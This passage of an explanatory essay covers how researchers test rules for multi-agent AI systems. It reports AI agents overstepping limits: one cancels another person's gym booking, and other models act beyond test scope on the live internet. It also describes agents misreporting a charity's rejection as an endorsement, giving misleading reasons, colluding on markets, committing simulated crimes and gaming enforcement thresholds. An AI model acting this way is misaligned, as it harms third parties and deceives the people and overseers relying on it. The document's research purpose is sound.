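| Mock services | Use a working imitation of a shop or calendar | Usually | Contains only the rules and faults its builder included |
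| Simulated counterparties | Talk and bargain with scripts or other models | Scripts yes, models often not | Strangers are only as varied as the builder makes them |
| Live services | Whatever the service allows | No | Mistakes affect real people |

In the used-car market, recorded pages would be enough for looking up the usual price of a car model. Payments would need a mock bank that tracks balances. A buyer who bluffs, gets angry or returns a week later would have to be simulated.

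Mock services are the weakest substitute for real ones when the goal is to find dangers that nobody has thought of. Taraz and colleagues cite a case from August 2026 in which a man asked whether his agent could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured interface. A mock version of the gym's booking service would have exposed this behaviour only if its builder had copied the security hole.

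Environments connected to the internet are better at revealing such behaviour, but the behaviour can then affect real people. The UK institute deliberately switched on internet access for its July test, a standard practice that it has since ended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Scientific American reports that a testing error also gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that these incidents had different causes but that in each case nobody was monitoring the test.

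In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Read-only access is a possible compromise, but an agent can still leak a secret by putting it in a search query or a web address.

A researcher could do most of the runs in a closed copy of a service, then a few on the live service with a person watching who can stop them. If the agents behave alike in both, the copy is probably good enough for that task. If they don't, the logs may show which part of the live service, missing from the copy, caused the difference.

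### AI Village as a field site

AI Village has been connected to the outside world from the start. The AI Digest, a research initiative that follows what AI systems can do, gave a group of agents their own virtual computers, a group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents working eight. Every few weeks the agents choose goals of their own, but they usually pursue a common goal, such as raising money for charity, for one to three weeks, so much of the time they are closer to a team than to a society.

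Kozobarich compares AI Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. An anthropologist who lives in a village can notice customs that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire, and AI Village has been useful in the same way. During a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as a sign of approval and repeated the claim in later messages. By the end, they were telling other people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

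The logs record each step by which a refusal became an endorsement, and unlike on Moltbook, observers know which agent wrote each message. This is good evidence that such a distortion can happen when agents running on several models work together with real organisations. The designer of a closed environment might never think to include a charity's automatic reply.

One village can't show how often or why agents exaggerate. These agents may have done so because summarising their memories removed the uncertainty, because they copied one another, or because their goal rewarded good news. The models, the goals and the number of agents have all changed over time, and the organisers also step in, for example by adding an automatic reminder for idle agents. Comparing the Village before and after a new model arrives would therefore mix the effects of several changes. Each agent's prompt also explains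 what the Village is, which would not happen in an ordinary office.

Researchers can base an experiment on an incident from the field. For example, they could send the same rejection to 50 closed groups of agents, let half the groups keep their full records and the other half only summaries, and count how many groups later describe the rejection as an endorsement. If the false claim appeared mainly in the groups with only summaries, summarising would be the likely cause.

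Kozobarich also refers to recent work on "open-world evaluations", which argues for studying such systems over long periods in richly detailed environments to learn how they will function in real workplaces. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) when it asks for testbeds with realistic tools, memory, budgets and communication channels. This approach is especially suited to questions about ability, because a single success proves that an agent can do something. A claim about how populations usually behave needs many separate populations, and few researchers can afford many long projects on the live internet.

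### A validity statement for the simulated office

Researchers could meet the Cooperative AI Foundation's demand for external validity by attaching a short statement to each finding, and the foundation also wants methods for checking such claims against data from deployed agents. For the main finding from the simulated office, the statement might read:

Agents running on the tested models will often give misleading reasons for a choice when they must keep the real reason secret, someone presses them to explain, and they cannot consult the person they represent. The rate of 107 in 140 applies only to the simulated office.

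Taraz and colleagues have the same reservation about their rates, because they all come from one scenario. Their further experiments help show which conditions a statement of the findings should include.

| Change to the office | Result |
|---|---|
| No instruction about confidentiality | Agents revealing the wish to avoid Bob rose from 29 to 71 per cent, and agents that misled nobody rose from 20 to 38 per cent |
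| A chair who does not press for reasons | False claims fell from 30 to 13 per cent, but misleading uses of true facts rose from 41 to 52 per cent |
| Alice dislikes Bob's mannerisms or accent instead of fearing harassment | Alice ended up working with Bob in 6 of 8 runs for each weaker reason, compared with 0 of 8 |
| Alice tells her agent directly which task she wants | Hardly any difference |

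The statement should therefore include confidentiality and pressure, though pressure seems to affect the kind of deception more than the amount. It can leave out whether the agent had to work out its user's wishes from old messages. It should probably also include the strength of the reason, but the evidence for that comes from eight runs per reason on two models.

The effect of the ban on consulting the user is the least certain, because the researchers never lifted it. In a real office, Alice's agent could ask her what to say. Every run also had a half-hour deadline and used one model for all five agents. The finding gives a company whose agents differ on these points a reason to run its own test, but it doesn't predict the result.

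To check the statement against real use, a company could collect cases in which an agent had to justify a decision about its user's work. For each case, it would record the reason the agent gave, whether someone had pressed for it, and the confidentiality instructions in force. The company could then show the reason privately to the user and ask whether it was the true one, so that nobody else had to read the user's messages. Some users might defend a convenient excuse, so the result would probably undercount false reasons.

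With 400 independent cases, the company could estimate the rate of misleading reasons to within about five percentage points. Cases from the same team are unlikely to be independent, however. If each team supplied ten cases with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number would be

400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 143

and the margin would widen to about eight points. A rate near zero in cases that met all the conditions would mean that the finding did not hold in that company. The check would need repeating whenever the company changed the model behind its agents.

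## Can rules for agent societies be tested before deployment?

An *institution* is a rule and the means of applying it, such as a vote, a market rule or a sanction. To test one in a simulation, researchers keep the agents and their surroundings the same, change the institution and compare what happens to the group. Project Sid did this with its tax law. The owner of a market could use this method to find out whether a rule works before real money depends on it, provided that deployed agents respond to the rule as the simulated ones did.

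### Two firms and a market to divide

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules against collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the sellers chose prices instead. The numbers below come from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which *Institutional AI* set out to replicate.

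Two firms can each make two products. Firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If the firms together make Q units of a product, each unit sells for

price = 100 − Q ÷ 2

If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, both firms make both products. They can earn more by dividing the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product and has no competitor.

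| | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73 | 60 |
| Price | $63 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm $356 more per round, at its customers' expense. As in the pricing experiment, the firms don't need a secret agreement to do this. Either firm could earn an extra $200 in one round by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival would see this and could do the same.

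Now add a rule that fines a firm for dividing the market. Let p be the chance that the firm has to pay in a given round, and S the size of the fine. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to divide the market if

p × S ≥ 356

A fine of $630, or 35 per cent of the firm's $1,800 profit, is enough to deter the firm if it has to pay in at least 56 per cent of rounds. A fine of the whole profit is enough if the firm has to pay in at least 20 per cent of rounds. If the rule is only a sentence in the prompt, S is zero, and a purely selfish firm would ignore it. But language models are trained to follow instructions, so they might obey a rule even when there is no penalty for breaking it.

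### A rule in the prompt and a rule with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of the market. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt included a fixed text prohibiting collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and warning that the firm's decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program checked the public record of each round. If a firm seemed to be dividing the market, the program warned it, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit, and could finally suspend it. Firms that changed course could regain good standing. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status and how to improve it.

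The researchers ran each version 90 times, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the market with the competitive outcome. The score depended on how much one firm dominated each product and how much each firm specialised.

| Outcome | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
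| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with mild collusion (score 1) | 11% | 11% | 48% |

The written rule made almost no difference on average. It seemed to help Grok-4 Fast, whose score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Fines lowered the score in all six pairings. If fines had no effect and each pairing is counted as one observation, the chance of all six scores moving in the same direction is 2 in 64, or about 3 per cent. The conclusion that fines lower the score therefore does not depend on treating all 90 runs as independent.

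The threat of a fine was rarely enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The notices also advised firms to diversify their products, which the fixed text did not do as directly. Sending the same notices without collecting fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

A more serious weakness is that the program punished firms for the same things that the researchers used to score collusion, and firms can harm customers without changing either measure. Suppose both firms in the example cut their output of both products by 23 per cent. Their market shares and specialisation stay the same, so the collusion score would be 0. But the price rises to $72, which is higher than in the divided market, and each firm earns $1,588 instead of $1,444. The program also checked for sudden joint changes, but it might miss a gradual cut. Average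 profits fell under the rule with fines, but the fines themselves reduced profits, so this does not show that customers paid less. Prices would be a better measure of success.

### Preventing crimes or punishing them

An institution can fine agents after they cause harm, or it can make the harmful action impossible. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared the two approaches in CoordX World, a rebuilt version of Emergence World. All three researchers had helped design the enforcement system they were testing, so they had an interest in the result. To limit bias, they pre-registered their four studies and published the code and the records of all 79 runs.

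The source code of Emergence World is not public, and its makers had not answered a request for it when the paper was finished. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore built their own version from the published prompts, agent profiles, constitution and logs. Their town had the same ten characters but fewer tools (39), and runs lasted two or three simulated days instead of 15. Every agent used a Grok model because the Grok world had been the most violent. The Grok version used in that world was no longer available, so they used another.

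Because crime gained the criminal nothing of value in the original logs, they also rewarded it from the second study on, raising the reward until a town without enforcement had at least ten crimes a day. The amount of crime in CoordX World is therefore partly their choice, and only the comparisons between rules are informative.

In the first study, recording every action without using the record made no clear difference. In another version, the software refused all punches, thefts, threats and arson, so there were no crimes. When the software instead allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents in one run used up their allowance of threats and moved on to punching. One of the three towns with a complete ban still collapsed when its agents ran out of energy.

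The next two studies tested punishment. A victim or witness could report a crime, and the criminal received a penalty if the report was proven. When proof was uncertain, a correct report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over a similar crime. For a punch, that is 30 per cent of the time. When proof was certain, the software looked up the crime in its records. Each figure in the table is the total for five runs.

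| Rule | Crimes in study 2 (three days) | Crimes in study 3 (two days) |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | Not tested |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 154 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 118 |
| Prevention | 0 | Not tested |

Punishment had little chance to reduce crime in the second study because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did. In the third study, they could report from anywhere, and about a third of crimes led to a report. In four of five pairs of runs, the run in which proof was certain had fewer crimes. But the third study had no towns without enforcement, so it can't show whether punishment reduced crime. The second study's unpoliced towns had 12.7 crimes a day, compared with 15.4 and 11.8 a day under the two kinds of punishment in the third.

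### Why didn't the punished agent stop?

One agent, Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Punished agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour after the penalty. Agents also took revenge on those who had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that penalties did not change the punished agent's behaviour, and that findings about deterring people may not apply to AI agents.

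Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation. A threat earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points

which is less than the gain. With uncertain proof it was only about 34 points. The researchers point out that crime still paid, so a perfectly rational agent would have carried on too. A penalty above about 240 points would have made threats unprofitable under certain proof. Without that test, the study shows that a weak penalty failed, which leaves open whether a strong one would work. The firms in the Cournot market, which could lose their whole profit for a round, did respond.

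Anchor was also an unusually hard case because its profile, that of Emergence World's conflict mediator, encourages fights. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. An agent with such a profile may value the fight more than the points. Rerunning the town with Anchor's profile rewritten would show whether punishment works on an agent that has not been told to cause trouble.

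The paper attributes the lower crime under certain proof to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But Anchor's fell slightly more, from 126 to 107. Either change could be due to chance, because towns with the same rules, characters and model differed widely. In the second study, the five towns with certain proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. The standard deviation is about 52, equal to the average. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a halving of crime would take about 64 towns per rule. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had five, so they ran no significance tests.

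The case for prevention does not depend on such comparisons, but it applies only to actions that software can recognise. Agents could still insult or mislead one another in permitted messages. The researchers did not measure this or how much useful activity a ban might block, and they did not let anyone attack the enforcement software. Some support comes from researchers who did not design this system. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly penalties or a court.

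### When the referee cheats

The first three studies had an honest referee. In the fourth, the ten agents belonged to three organisations, and in some runs one organisation ran the town's only enforcement system. While the system was honest, there were no crimes. Then the researchers programmed it to let that organisation's agents commit crimes, to delete the evidence and to accuse innocent agents from the other two.

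Over five runs, the agents committed 71 crimes. The referee upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints but upheld all 55 false accusations. When every organisation checked each action for itself, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers expected both results from the design, so the results mainly confirm that the software worked as intended.

The agents' reactions were less predictable. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and no agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation, although the town's rules allowed it. The researchers had expected the victims to stop reporting or to retaliate. Two days may be too short for distrust to build up. Still, it would be unwise to rely on these agents to notice that an institution had turned against them.

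### Markets with walls and brakes

A real market would need much more than a single fine or ban. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a set of institutions for economies of AI agents. They worry that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that buy one another's skills. Nobody would have built this network on purpose, and people might not notice it at first. The researchers want people to build an intentional agent economy, as defined earlier, before an emergent one develops.

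In their bounded markets, agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and people would check important actions before they affected the real world. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suddenly. To discourage agents from filling a shared database with repetitive text, a fee could be much higher for an entry 95 per cent redundant with existing ones than for a new and useful one.

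These rules are one of four layers of protection, along with minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. The layers back one another up only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If the agents and the AI systems that monitor them run on the same model, one blind spot could cause two layers to fail at once.

The proposal has no experimental results, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of its measures are not yet fully developed. They identify a basic conflict they call the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but harm can also escape through every channel to the outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds that guardrails must be in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want people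 to build and compare several market designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

Simulation is well suited to some of these comparisons. In the used-car market, for instance, a researcher could start a price crash from the same saved state many times, with and without a circuit breaker, and measure how far prices fall and how many honest sales the breaker prevents. Simulation is less suited to testing whether people can check important actions, because real overseers get tired and have thousands of other requests waiting.

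### Could stronger agents game the rules?

Researchers choose a rule's thresholds by watching how today's agents behave, and stronger agents may find ways around those thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose their fines in preliminary runs, fixed them, and then collected new data, which guards against mistaking a lucky setting for a good one. But all three of their models were small or fast versions, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the rule weakens as agents improve. The researchers acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds.

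Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any limit they know about, for example by spacing out transactions to avoid tripping a circuit breaker. They recommend that the conditions for intervention be secret and changeable, as in a financial audit. If limits are secret, though, honest agents can't easily avoid them, and their owners can't tell whether the operator is enforcing them fairly, which is how the cheating referee got away with it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead put the rules and penalties in a public document. An experiment could compare these approaches by applying the same fines with published, secret and randomly changing thresholds, and repeating each version with stronger models.

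A rule's designer can also pay people to look for weaknesses in it. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, backed by nearly £50 million, is building an Arena to do this. The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027.

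ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's thesis, describes a plan to score agents both on completing tasks and on obeying security policies, such as not leaking private data. Scoring both is sensible, because an agent that refused to deal with anyone could obey every security policy without completing any tasks. The Arena should be much better than a laboratory at finding loopholes, because attackers have money to gain. Like AI Village, it will be worse at comparing rules, because the agents will keep changing. But researchers could use a loophole found there as the starting point for controlled runs in a simulation.

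ARIA also recognises that the programme could make some problems worse. It wants agents to be able to make binding commitments using advanced cryptography, but it warns in its thesis that uncontrolled agents could use the same skills to form cartels against people.

### Who could impose a rule?

An experimenter can impose any rule on every agent in a simulation, but deployed agents act for different people or organisations, and often no one can impose a rule on all of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations accept common rules for a shared platform, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared the paper for the Australian government, which published it on 10 August.

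The lack of authority is a weak objection for shared platforms, because the owner of an online marketplace can fine or exclude agents, just as Moltbook's owner could reset every login. The marketplace's owner could also use results from a simulated market to set its rules. On the open internet, a simulation can show what a rule would achieve if everyone adopted it, but principals may have good reasons not to. Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, which would work only if customers valued safety and trusted the certificates.

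Researchers could test whether agents would adopt a rule by letting them choose between a market with fines and one without. If the dishonest agents all chose the market without fines, a successful test in which every agent had to accept fines would have been misleading. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study of public-goods games in which agents could choose whether to join an institution that punished free riders. Models trained to reason often stayed out and contributed little, while some simpler models joined and cooperated.

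Agents might also write their own rules. An ARIA-funded project, which Marro describes in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, studied whether agents that don't trust one another can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts. Such contracts need no central authority, but they protect only the parties who sign them. For example, two sellers could sign a contract to keep prices high, and someone else would have to represent their customers' interests. ARIA's open questions include who should decide system-wide rules, and how.

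Recent policy documents call for better tests but don't settle who should act on the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, announced on 2 September 2026, came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It calls for evaluations and sandboxes that show how agents behave when they interact with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or fall under hostile influence. It also calls for standard agent identities, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance. The foundation is a charity, so its proposals have no legal force.

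The Australian report identifies the evaluation of multi-agent systems as one of the gaps that other safeguards depend on closing. It describes who is in a position to control each risk and where no one is, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything. Liability and procurement rules may be the most practical way to put authority behind tests, because a government or an insurer can demand evidence from the organisations it deals with even if it can't govern every agent those organisations encounter. For example, before a public agency let its AI purchasing agents use a private marketplace, it could ask the owner to show how the marketplace's rules had performed in tests with agents rewarded for breaking them.
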